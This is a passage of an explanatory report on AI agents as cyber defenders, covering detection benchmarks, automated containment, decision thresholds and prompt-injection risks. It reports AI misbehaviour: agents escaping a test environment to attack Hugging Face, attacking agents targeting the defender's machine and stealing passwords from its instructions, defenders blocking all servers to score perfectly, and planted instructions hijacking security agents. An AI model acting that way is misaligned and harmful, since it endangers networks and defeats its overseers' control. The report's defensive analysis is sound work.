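The most discouraging results come from *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), a paper from Simbian, which sells an automated security platform. The benchmark gave AI agents databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records containing traces of real attack techniques, and asked them to flag the exact time of every malicious event. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events in every category of attacker behaviour. None of the five models passed. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of malicious events.

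Simbian later extended the test to 11 models, and again none passed. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* gives the best score as 4.49%, again for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5 at 2.24%. Some models stopped searching before using all their queries because they had concluded they were finished. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* reports 46% success for Claude Opus 4.6, but this appears to be a separate score for how much of the range of attacks it covered.

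The model that scored 4.49% might still have caught a larger share of attacks, because one attack can produce many malicious events and finding a few of them may be enough to raise the alarm. But the best model in the original test reached the pass mark in only 5 of 13 categories, so it would have left large gaps in an investigation.

Simbian also has a commercial interest. Its chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, who co-wrote the benchmark, argues that models need additional software around them to be good at defence, and Simbian sells such software. The company told SecurityBrief that it had reached 95% accuracy with such techniques in customers' systems. That figure isn't comparable with 4.49%, because accuracy counts harmless events too. In the earlier example, a program that never raised an alert would be right about 99.99% of events.

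Models also show serious weaknesses in more independent tests, but they fail less uniformly. Anand and colleagues, who work at two American universities and Google, tested five models on 51 scenarios. On the public dataset, every model recognised all five attacks in the triage task, and GPT-5 found both cases of data theft without a false alarm. Lateral movement was much harder to detect. The best model found 7 of 19 instances, and GPT-5 found one. The models tended to treat odd file names and bursts of activity as attacks. When they identified a real attack, their explanations were mostly accurate.

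Wang and colleagues' SecLog-Bench, from October 2026, tests a narrower skill. Eight models received short selections of records that the researchers had already linked to an attack. They had to decide whether the attack was in preparation, under way or successful, or whether the evidence was insufficient. The best model was right 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, which is worrying for a defender who wants to know how far an intruder has got. The models may have been at a slight disadvantage because they saw a compressed version of the evidence that the human reviewers used to set the correct answers.

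Investigation is hard partly because it gives little feedback. An attacker finds out when an exploit works, but an investigator doesn't know how many malicious events there are or when the search is complete. That may explain why some models in Simbian's test stopped early. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compared 11 models on incident analysis and found steady progress over 18 months, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 well ahead of earlier models. This progress already casts doubt on Kumar's conclusion that models' defensive skills, unlike their attacking skills, won't keep improving. Developers have since released much stronger models, so all these scores probably understate what a defender could get today, though it's unclear by how much.

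### Reconstructing an attack from logs

AI can do much of the reading when investigators reconstruct an intrusion. Hugging Face used it this way in July and estimated that the work took hours instead of days. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in a controlled test by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, analysts with AI help finished investigations 45% to 61% faster than those without it and were more accurate.

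AI analysis worked less well for the people who investigated the same July incident from OpenAI's side. METR and Redwood Research had so many messages and logs from more than 1,200 agents that they had to rely on AI models to analyse them. *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who wrote that the AI analysis was "often missing key details, wrong", overconfident or very hard to understand.

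The two accounts are compatible because the investigators were asking different questions. Hugging Face mainly wanted to know what the intruder had done. If a model lists a credential as stolen, an analyst can check the log entry. METR and Redwood also wanted to know why the agents acted as they did and how they influenced each other. A model can write a persuasive answer to these questions from a handful of messages, but checking it may require reading thousands more. Fast analysis also isn't necessarily accurate, and neither Hugging Face's estimate nor Greenblatt's remark gives an error rate.

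Analysis cannot recover what the records leave out. OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' logs, and Hugging Face's records could show that the attack had ended but not fully why. According to Kahn, METR and Redwood found that Hugging Face was able to overcome the attack because many of the attacking agents had ceased to exist, probably when OpenAI ended their test runs without realising what the agents were doing. An AI model with only Hugging Face's logs could easily have concluded that the defenders had stopped the attack on their own.

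An intruder can also tamper with the evidence by leaving false trails or using prompt injection against the investigating model. Anand and colleagues did not test attacks designed to mislead a model, so their finding that explanations are mostly accurate may not hold against an intruder that expects an AI investigator. Asking the model to explain its answer offers limited protection, because the explanation may not reflect how the model reached that answer.

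A better safeguard is to make the model cite a specific record for every claim and have a person check the most important claims. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a set of 794 test cases based on real incidents, scores investigations by a similar rule. It assumes that nothing happened unless the investigation finds concrete evidence beyond the original alert.

A claim about an attack needs more checking when a mistake would do more harm. Replacing a credential that the intruder never took is usually a small nuisance, but missing one that it did take can let it back in. A defender can therefore replace all the credentials that may have been stolen without first verifying each one. Naming the attacker needs much more care, because a confident mistake could lead a company or a government to blame the wrong party.

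## Containing an attack automatically

A defender that has reconstructed an attack still has to change something on its own network to stop it. Most such changes also disrupt legitimate work, and if the alarm was false, they cause that disruption without stopping any attack.

### Containment actions and their costs

| Action | Effect on an intruder | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | The intruder loses contact with the machine | Its user or service goes offline, and if it handles logins, work may stop across the organisation |
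| Block a connection | Traffic to one address or port stops | Updates, backups or monitoring that use the same route stop too |
| Revoke a credential | A stolen password or key stops working | People and programs that rely on it lose access until someone replaces it |
| Rebuild a machine | Whatever the intruder left there is gone | The machine is out of service for hours, and unsaved data and evidence may be lost |

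Defenders usually combine these actions because each leaves gaps. An attacker whose address is blocked can switch to another. Disabling a user's account does not stop malicious code already running on the user's machine, which is why Microsoft added machine isolation to its Defender security software. In July, Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

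Attackers most want the machines that are most disruptive to isolate. A domain controller is the server that manages accounts and logins on a Windows network. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that intruders breached a domain controller in more than 78% of attacks directed by people. In more than 35% of cases, the domain controller was also the main machine that spread the ransomware. Isolating it might stop the attack, but it might also stop every employee from logging in. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes how administrators can restrict such a server according to its role instead of cutting it off completely.

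### The timing condition

Containment prevents an attacker from reaching a goal only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time the attacker needs to reach the goal,

with both sides counted from the attacker's first move. An intruder who wants one password may have it within seconds, while one who wants to encrypt a whole network may need hours or days. A slow defender can therefore lose the password and still save the network.

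Microsoft published timings for an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. Microsoft's software took 102 seconds after the first alerts to decide to isolate the affected machine, and another 26 seconds to isolate it. The total of 128 seconds excludes the time taken to detect the attack. According to Microsoft's timeline, a user opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, and the first alerts came at 09:23. The attacker may have had most of an hour before those alerts, though Microsoft found no sign that the attacker moved to other machines.

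Waiting for a person to approve a response can take longer than detection and isolation combined. Suppose an attacker needs two hours, the software detects the attack in ten minutes and isolation takes one minute. If an analyst approves the isolation within 15 minutes, the defender finishes with more than an hour and a half to spare. If the alert comes at noon on Saturday and nobody reads it until nine on Monday, the decision alone takes 45 hours, a delay that better detection can't make up for. At Hugging Face, the agents went from their first commands to administrative access in less than 13 hours during a weekend.

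### When to act on an uncertain alarm

A defender rarely knows for certain that an alarm is real, so it has to weigh the cost of a mistake against the cost of an attack. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *C* the cost of containing something harmless and *L* the loss from an attack that nobody stops. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper when

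*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a wrongful containment costs $20,000 and an unstopped attack costs $500,000, the threshold is 20,000 / 520,000, or about 4%. At that level, roughly 24 of every 25 containments would be wrongful. This is acceptable because one unstopped attack costs as much as 25 wrongful containments.

The threshold for acting varies greatly between actions. If isolating an office laptop by mistake costs $500, the defender should isolate it once the probability of an attack reaches 0.1%. If cutting off a hospital's login server by mistake costs $2 million, the threshold is 80%.

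The rule assumes that containment prevents the entire loss. If it would prevent only a tenth of it, perhaps because the intruder has already copied most of the data, the threshold in the $20,000 example rises from 4% to 29%. A defender that has missed the timing condition should therefore be more reluctant to take disruptive action. The rule also leaves out the cost of containment when the alarm is real. Including that cost barely changes the 4% threshold but raises the 29% threshold to 40%.

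A more serious problem is that the defender needs a realistic estimate of *p* and can't get one simply by asking the model. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested language models on alerts from a simulated company and compared their stated confidence with the truth. He used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Two Google models scored 0.25 and 0.18. Small models that Canale had trained for the job stated 90% confidence in every answer.

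Training can also give a model the wrong threshold for dismissing alerts. Canale trained one of the small models with reinforcement learning, giving it points for correct verdicts. Under his scoring, dismissing an alert earned more points on average than sending it to a person whenever the probability of an attack was below 40%. After training, the model dismissed between 43% and 86% of alerts about kinds of attack it had not seen before, up from 36%. Canale suggests that the scoring caused this increase but could not prove it. A heavier penalty for dismissing attacks had mixed results.

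The simple rule also leaves out the option of asking a person. Let *q* be the probability that a real attack succeeds before that person decides. If the person then decides correctly and their time costs little, waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *q* × *L*. Acting at once is better when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *q* × *L*). With the same costs as before, this gives:

| Chance that the attack succeeds before a person decides | Act at once if the probability of an attack exceeds |
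|---|---|
| 5% | 44% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 4% |

The same company could reasonably require approval on a Tuesday afternoon and let its software act alone on a Saturday night.

### When the attacker provokes the alarm

The analysis so far treats false alarms as accidents. An attacker who can cause them can use containment to harm the defender, since each false alarm causes the defender a loss of *C* and may require almost no resources from the attacker.

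CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes how Marcio Enriquez, a student at the security training organisation SANS Institute, tested this on Microsoft's software. Enriquez built a network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder working from several of them. The software classified the activity as an attack with high confidence and disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, so nobody could get into the domain.

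The software correctly detected hostile activity, which an attacker would need a foothold in the network to produce. A stricter threshold probably would not have helped, because the imitation had already triggered high-confidence detections. The total harm was also much greater than 18 times the harm of disabling one account. A defender in this position should consider the harm from all the actions an attacker could provoke, not just the next one. The defender could limit how many accounts the software may disable in an hour, or keep an emergency administrator account that the software can't disable. That account would need strong protection, because an attacker who learned of it would target it.

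Automatic containment can also confuse the people it is supposed to help. Enriquez describes a case from 2025 in which Microsoft's software responded to a stolen password by disabling the account and restricting logins on several machines. The analysts did not realise their own software was doing this, so they thought an intruder was spreading through the network and called in the security leadership.

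Microsoft declined to comment on Enriquez's paper. It advises customers to leave automatic containment on, because even a few extra minutes can help an intruder, but to exclude particular users or machines where necessary. Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, also thinks these tools are important for understaffed security teams, but warns that attackers can use a badly configured one to lock out administrators and delay the response.

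### AI defenders against an AI attacker

The most extensive test of AI containment put attacking and defending agents on the same cyber ranges, which are networks for practicing attack and defense. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first let an attacker work unopposed, then repeated some of the attacks against AI defenders. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, and others for CYBER RANGES, which supplied two of the networks.

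Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker whenever there was an AI defender. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on an organisation's own machines. Defenders could change firewall rules, stop programs, replace passwords, isolate machines and set up decoys without approval. They also had administrator passwords and maps of the network, which were big advantages over an attacker that had to find its own way.

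Without AI defenders, the attacker succeeded at 41% to 100% of its objectives, depending on the set of networks. The low figure comes from MHBench, a set of open-source test networks, where the attacker had an hour on each of eight networks and took 67 of 164 flags. The researchers then defended two of those networks in three ways:

| Network and defence | Flags taken | Cost with Opus 4.6 defending | Cost with alias2-mini defending |
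|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, no defender | 6 of 6 | – | – |
| 6 machines, one agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | $10.39 | $7.88 |
| 6 machines, an agent on each | 0 of 6 | $11 | $51 |
| 6 machines, one central agent | 0 of 6 | $2.81 | $6.41 |
| 30 machines, no defender | 20 of 30 | – | – |
| 30 machines, one agent protecting one machine | 18 to 21 of 30 | $1.85 to $2.30 | $2.65 to $15 |
| 30 machines, an agent on each | 0 of 30 | $63 | $2.15 |
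| 30 machines, one central agent | 0 of 30 | $1.31 | $2.05 |

Protecting one machine achieved little because the attacker could use another with the same flaw. A central agent with control of every machine stopped the attacker completely for a few dollars. The costs vary too erratically for a finer comparison. For example, thirty copies of alias2-mini cost far less than six copies.

However, on the larger network the defenders got their perfect score by setting firewalls that made every server unreachable. The test counted flags and did not penalize outages. A company that did this would stop the intruder but also halt its own business. One agent protecting a single web server lost its own access by blocking all traffic before adding the exceptions.

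Much of this was prevention rather than a response to anything the defenders had detected. On the six-machine network, alias2-mini finished its initial changes in three to five minutes and Opus 4.6 in four to fifteen, while the attacker took 29 minutes to capture a flag when there was no defender. Prevention is a good way to meet the timing condition, but it works best for a defender that knows its network and can change it before an attack begins.

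The networks from CYBER RANGES were harder. On one that imitated a health provider and a government agency, Opus 4.6 defended with a 30-minute head start, which it used to remove old malware and add 17 firewall rules. It contained the attacker 48 minutes after the attack began, taking 32 minutes to detect it and another 16 to block it. The attacker tried other routes for about six more hours and took over no machines. The average intruder in CrowdStrike's data also took 48 minutes to reach a second machine, so the same response could have come too late if the early firewall changes had not kept the attacker outside.

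The comparison with the undefended network is somewhat unfair because the defended test was much shorter. The attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the undefended network, and took only three machines in its first four-hour session. The defended test ended after less than seven hours, though the attacker had made no significant progress by then.

When alias2-mini defended this network, the attacker again took over no machines, but the model did little to prevent it. It put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, which were already in place, kept the attacker out.

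The other network imitated a technology company. Without a defender, the attacker took 11 machines in just over four hours. With Opus 4.6 defending, it took six machines in about twelve hours, but it still gained control of the domain. The defender had replaced every domain password but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found a record of the defender's commands and read a new administrator password from it.

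A monitoring system often has access to every machine and records what administrators do, so an intruder who controls it gains both the access and the records. In three of the four attacks the researchers analysed, the attacker used monitoring tools against the network. An AI defender makes this risk worse if it changes passwords with commands that the logs record in plain text. The defender has to secure the monitoring system before replacing passwords, or the new ones may leak too.

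On the same network, alias2-mini noticed suspicious activity after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, and removed malware that Opus 4.6 had left alone. But it replaced no passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine by disabling password logins without setting up another way in. The attacker took 11 machines, as many as with no defender. The researchers think better instructions could help alias2-mini, because they had written its prompt for Opus 4.6. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

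These results do not fit the headline claim that AI defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% appears to be six machines out of the 11 taken without a defender. The range leaves out alias2-mini's failure on that network and the tests with one protected machine, in which the attacker took 60% to 70% of the flags. The study is still good evidence that AI defenders can slow or stop a capable attacker, but much weaker evidence that small local models can replace the strongest ones when the defence depends on judgement.

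Real attackers may also be harder to contain. The researchers told their attacker to be stealthy, but it made thousands of login attempts and was easy to notice. They also had to forbid it from attacking the defender's machine, after attackers that could not reach their targets tried to widen the attack. In one early test, the attacker read the defender's instructions on a computer the two shared and used the administrator passwords it found there.

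### Restricting the model to listed actions

Restricting an AI defender's actions can keep it from locking itself out by changing login settings. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) built a system in which a model investigates but ordinary software carries out the actions. For each type of investigation, a manifest file lists the actions the model may request and the details it must provide. The model can search the telemetry a limited number of times, then must submit a structured report. The software carries out a request only if the report has the right format and names a listed action.

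The researchers tested this on a simulated attack modelled on DarkSide, the criminal group behind the 2021 ransomware attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline. One agent looked for infected machines contacting the attacker's server, and another looked for data theft. The only permitted action was to block a network connection. Each of three models ran both tasks three times, for 18 trials.

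The system contained the attack in 13 trials, leaving one infected machine and no stolen files. In four others it rejected the model's answer as malformed, and in one it accepted a valid report that called for no action. Those five attacks ran to completion, with seven infected machines and four stolen files. The system contained the attack in all six trials with GPT-5.2, five with Claude 3.5 Haiku and two with GPT-4o-mini.

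Successful blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the system first prompted the model. Like Microsoft's 128 seconds, this time covers the decision and the action but not the detection, because another program had issued an alert before the model received a prompt.

The strict format prevents the software from guessing what a model meant and possibly blocking the wrong thing. But rejecting a report leaves the attacker free to continue. In one of the four rejected cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight structured reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer. The software discarded all eight because the model might have changed its conclusion. It would be sensible for the software to ask the model once more and then call a person.

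Restricting a model to a list of permitted actions does not ensure that it chooses the right target. If an intruder misleads the model with hidden instructions, it still can't run arbitrary commands, but it can request a permitted block on an important server. Barbieri and colleagues propose requiring the target to appear in the evidence the model has seen. Their software did not enforce this during the trials, although a later check found that every block had hit the attacker's server. The rule would still allow blocks on harmless machines, because they appear in the evidence too. In one trial, the same address carried both the attacker's traffic and the defender's monitoring data, on different ports. GPT-5.2 blocked the right port, but blocking the whole address would have cut off the monitoring.

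The researchers ran no trials without an attack, so they could not measure how often the system would block legitimate traffic. The system also had neither blocks that expire automatically nor special rules for shared servers. Both would reduce *C*, the harm done by a mistake, which the list of actions limits only loosely.

### How much human approval to require

Software can act without waiting for approval and let a person reverse the action later. This works well if the action is easy to reverse. Staff can reconnect an isolated laptop in minutes, but they can't recover evidence from a machine the software has wiped. So it makes sense to let software isolate ordinary workstations but require a person to approve rebuilding machines or isolating login servers. For cases in between, the software could request approval and act if nobody responds before a deadline.

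Canale compared human review with automatic action on 73 simulated attacks. When a person reviewed every alert, the defender contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and needed 76 reviews a day. In the automatic version, the software isolated a machine or account if a model was at least 80% confident that it was hostile, and closed the alert if the model judged it harmless. A person saw only the remaining six alerts a day. The median time fell to 8.9 minutes, but the defender contained only 17 attacks.

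The automatic version probably did worse because the model could also dismiss alerts, and in Canale's other tests models dismissed many real attacks. A defender could let the model isolate machines but not dismiss alerts, and send every other alert to a person. This would keep much of the speed and miss fewer attacks, although it would save the analysts less work. Canale did not test this arrangement for containment.

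Two of the software's 16 daily actions hit harmless targets, such as an engineer dealing with an emergency. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced this to 1.3 out of 14. The share of mistakes was this low partly because attacks were frequent, at about 49 a day in a simulated company of 200 people. If the company suffered one attack a week and harmless look-alikes remained as common, only about 2% of the actions would hit a real attack. This is below the 4% threshold, so the actions would cost more than they saved if each mistake cost $20,000. They would still be worthwhile if each mistake cost $500.

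Measurements from systems in use are scarce and come mainly from the companies that sell them. Microsoft says its software isolates a machine only above a high confidence threshold "maintained at 99% precision", meaning that 99 of every 100 such verdicts should be correct. Before releasing new detectors widely, Microsoft tests them without letting them act, and customers' staff can undo every automatic action. Isolation currently covers only workstations and ends automatically after a time. The time limit reduces the harm from a false alarm, but an infected machine may come back online if nobody investigates a real alarm over the weekend.

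trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* points out that the 99% figure describes the detectors' output and is not a false-alarm rate for the whole system in use. It also says nothing about missed attacks, since software can be right almost every time it acts and still act on very few of them.

By the rule above, a 99% threshold for each action would suit a defender for whom a wrongful isolation did 99 times as much harm as a missed attack. Few customers can be in that position. Microsoft has its own reasons for caution, because many companies have been unwilling to let software disconnect working machines, and a few bad outages might lead them to turn the software off. But a customer with nobody on duty at weekends might prefer a lower threshold. To choose one, the customer would need to know how many machines the software isolates, how many of those were clean, and how many attacks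 the software misses.

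## The arguments for and against AI defenders

Supporters of AI defenders argue that attackers who use AI are becoming too fast and too numerous for people to handle, and that AI would help organizations use the advantages they have in defending their own networks. Supporters seldom claim that these systems are reliable. Critics object that an attacker can turn an AI defender against its owner, that different models may miss the same attacks, and that older precautions would do more good.

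### Speed and scale

In its technical report on the July intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or that attackers' limited attention will hold them back. Groups of agents can try several routes at once and combine weaknesses that look minor separately. OpenAI therefore called for "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes". Hugging Face also recommended "using AI on defense to keep pace". In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) apply similar reasoning to the European Union. They argue that AI shortens the time between an intruder's first look at a network and the damage, so Europe can no longer rely so heavily on responding afterwards.

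Attacks have sped up, but a language model isn't always the fastest way to respond. Conventional software can block a connection or lock an account within seconds when an event matches a fixed rule. A model is more useful when someone would otherwise have to read and combine varied evidence, though in tests models sometimes took half an hour or longer to do this. Some delays can also be fixed more cheaply, for example by improving how staff are woken at weekends.

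The argument from scale is stronger. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tailored attack used to require a lot of expert labour. Attackers therefore concentrated on a few valuable targets or sent the same crude attack to thousands. Less valuable targets were fairly safe from tailored attacks.

An attack is worth trying if the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of the attempt. Suppose a successful attack on a small company yields $20,000. An expert who succeeds one time in five, and whose time costs $5,000 per attempt, loses $1,000 per attempt on average. An agent that succeeds one time in a hundred but costs $50 per attempt makes $150 on average. The agent is a much worse hacker than the expert, but its owner can profit and repeat the attack on thousands of companies.

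Zhuo and colleagues argued in February 2026 that unreliability may not deter criminals from using AI agents, since the first phishing kits were also unreliable and criminals adopted them because they were cheap. Attacks since then have mostly supported this argument.

If they are right, the organisations that lose most are those that can least afford a security team, such as the hospitals, municipalities and small utilities that Csernatoni and Pawlak mention. These organisations may still struggle to use an AI defender well, because someone has to choose it, connect it to the right records and deal with the alerts it passes on. The Axios article *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reports that some security teams already feel overwhelmed by the choice of products. A small hospital would probably do better with protection run by its email or cloud supplier,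 though this would make it more dependent on that supplier.

Defenders also have advantages. They hold the telemetry, know which machines matter and can fix a flaw before anyone attacks it. Anne Neuberger, a cybersecurity expert cited by the think tank CEPA, says that the first steps of exploiting a network and defending it look the same, and expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end.

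The best evidence for AI defenders comes from a contest that DARPA, an American defence research agency, held in 2025. AI systems had to find and repair 63 flaws planted in real open-source software, without human help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that they found 54 of the flaws and produced accepted patches for about two-thirds. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. An attacker could run the same search, but only the software's owners can change the official version.

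However, the systems missed nine of the planted flaws, and an attacker may need only one. A patch also protects users only after they install it. Zhuo and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI will benefit attackers more than defenders, partly because finding flaws doesn't tell a defender how attackers will use them. They propose training AI agents to attack, confining them to closely monitored test networks, and using what those agents discover to train others that can only defend.

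Zhuo and colleagues' plan could work, but only if the attacking agents stay confined. Five months after they proposed it, OpenAI's agents left a test environment that the company had meant to isolate. The plan calls for strict isolation, so the incident doesn't refute it, but it does show that the attacking agents could escape and carry out the kind of attacks the plan is supposed to prevent.

### Prompt injection against AI defenders

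An AI defender has to read files, emails and log entries that an attacker may have written. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry, demonstrated the danger with an attack they called Friendly Fire. They asked AI agents to check a piece of outside software for security problems, and instructions planted in the software led the agents to run an attacker's program on the user's own computer.

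ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* describes a test of an attack on three of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in modes that let the agent approve its own commands. The same attack worked on all four without changes. The test doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed in practice, but it suggests that switching developers would offer little protection.

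The weakness arises because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is examining as text, and cannot reliably distinguish the text it should follow from the rest. The AI Now Institute concludes that developers cannot fix this within the model. It advises against using any agent that reads untrusted material if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach important systems, or if people use its output to make security decisions. The last condition would rule out almost every AI defender, including one that only sorts alerts.

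The usual reply is that defenders should limit what the agent can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body that represents AI developers, recommends "deterministic" controls. These are ordinary software restrictions, such as sandboxes, that apply regardless of what the model has read. An agent without permission to contact the internet can't do so, even if it reads a malicious file containing instructions to do so.

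Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison for deciding which permissions to remove. An agent is especially dangerous if it can read private information, take in material from outsiders and send messages out. An AI defender can hardly work without the first two abilities. But it can often investigate on a machine with no route to the outside, where a hijacked agent could not send stolen credentials directly to the attacker.

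Such an agent could still classify a real attack as harmless. A defender can limit this risk by letting the model move alerts up the queue but never close them. Hidden instructions could then waste the analysts' time or push a real alert behind false ones, but they couldn't close it. For a team that never looks at most of its alerts, the risk is probably worth taking, and the institute's advice seems too strict.

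The advice is much more persuasive for agents that contain attacks. In tests, the defending agents that were best at stopping attackers had administrator passwords for the machines they protected. An intruder who hijacked such an agent would get the same access. Limiting the agent to a short list of actions reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

Restrictions can also fail because of ordinary bugs. In February 2026 Microsoft confirmed that one had let its 365 Copilot assistant summarise confidential emails for weeks, despite settings that should have prevented it. Csernatoni and Pawlak use this case to argue that companies should design permissions with AI in mind from the start. Human approval provides some protection, but it adds delay and little safety when people approve requests automatically, and the AI Now Institute warns that people under time pressure tend to trust the machine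 or get tired of its requests.

### Shared blind spots

A defender might add a second model to catch the attacks that the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether the two models miss the same attacks.

Suppose each model misses a share *q* of attacks. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both models miss exactly the same attacks. The share that both miss is

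*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If each model misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second model catches 45% of the attacks that the first one missed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a more general version of this formula, which lets the two models have different error rates. They had 15 open-weight models judge factual claims and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. When they read the judgements from the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The table applies those figures to attacks.

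| Attacks that each model misses | Both miss, independent errors | Both miss, correlation 0.26 | Both miss, correlation 0.36 | Both miss, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 12% |

Choosing a second model from another family helps only a little. If each model misses 10% of attacks, it lowers the share of attacks that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both models' miss rates would lower that share to 2%, even if they came from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues found similarly small effects. Pairing models from different families reduced shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgements, but raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A defender choosing a second model should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

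However, accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more closely matched errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The 60% can't be used as *ρ* in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

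Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, *n* models with average correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, which gives about 2.2 for these nine and only about 2.6 for an unlimited number of such models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the models were independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found little diversity among models from 20 providers.

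These studies used general questions, and their results may not apply to intrusions. Tests on software security show similar results, though they cover writing and checking code instead of catching intruders. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave six models 450 programming tasks that are easy to complete insecurely. The best model produced working, secure code for 113 of them. At least one of the six succeeded on 198, so combining models helped, but all six failed on the other 252. If each model had succeeded on 20% of the tasks, independently of the others, at least one would have succeeded on about 74% of them instead of 44%. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested whether models could find flaws in existing code, and found some flawed samples that every model missed and some harmless ones that every model flagged.

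Ghanem offers two explanations. The first is that some problems are hard for everyone. In a well-known experiment, 27 programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. The second is that AI models, even those from rival developers, learn from much of the same public code and documentation. Two organisations with separate staff and budgets can therefore meet the usual standards for independent checking while relying on the same model or very similar ones.

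If an attacker uses the same model as the defender, the model may choose attacks that look normal to the defender's copy, and the attacker can practise on another copy until an attack gets through. Ghanem suggests measuring the first effect for software flaws by comparing how often a model misses flaws that a particular model created with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. The same method would work for intrusions. Ghanem treats the idea that models fail together when they build, defend and attack software as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured it directly across all three roles.

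The few tests that used the same model for attack and defence suggest that the defender can still succeed. Claude Opus 4.8's decoys stopped most attacks by another copy of the model. Opus 4.6 kept another copy of itself from capturing anything on two test networks, though on one of them only by shutting everyone out. The attacker had not practised against the defence beforehand in either case.

Attackers practising against a defence before they attack is a realistic threat, but it isn't specific to AI defenders. McKerchar's *When the "attacker" is an AI agent* reports that analysts at the security company Sophos found someone using a dozen AI agents to look for ways past conventional detection software. Within days, the agents produced nearly 80 modules and tested more than 70 techniques. An attacker who has the defender's model but not the defender's decoys, rules and records of normal activity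 can practise against only part of the defence, so defenders have a reason to keep those details private even if they use a popular model.

Ghanem also recommends checks that don't learn from the same data, such as conventional analysis software and mathematical proofs. Suppose a model misses 10% of attacks, and a simple set of rules misses 30% but for unrelated reasons. Together they miss 3%, which is better than two models of the same family that each miss 10% and together miss 4.2%. This advantage disappears if the correlation between the model and the rules reaches about 0.1, as it might if quiet attacks are hard for both to detect. But rules usually take little computing power, and an attacker can't use persuasive text to make them ignore something. An analyst can also provide an independent check, but only by looking at the evidence before reading the model's assessment.

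### The case for ordinary controls

Many security specialists think defenders would gain more from precautions that predate AI agents. These include installing fixes promptly, giving each account only the rights it needs (least privilege) and separating networks so that an intruder in one can't easily reach another.

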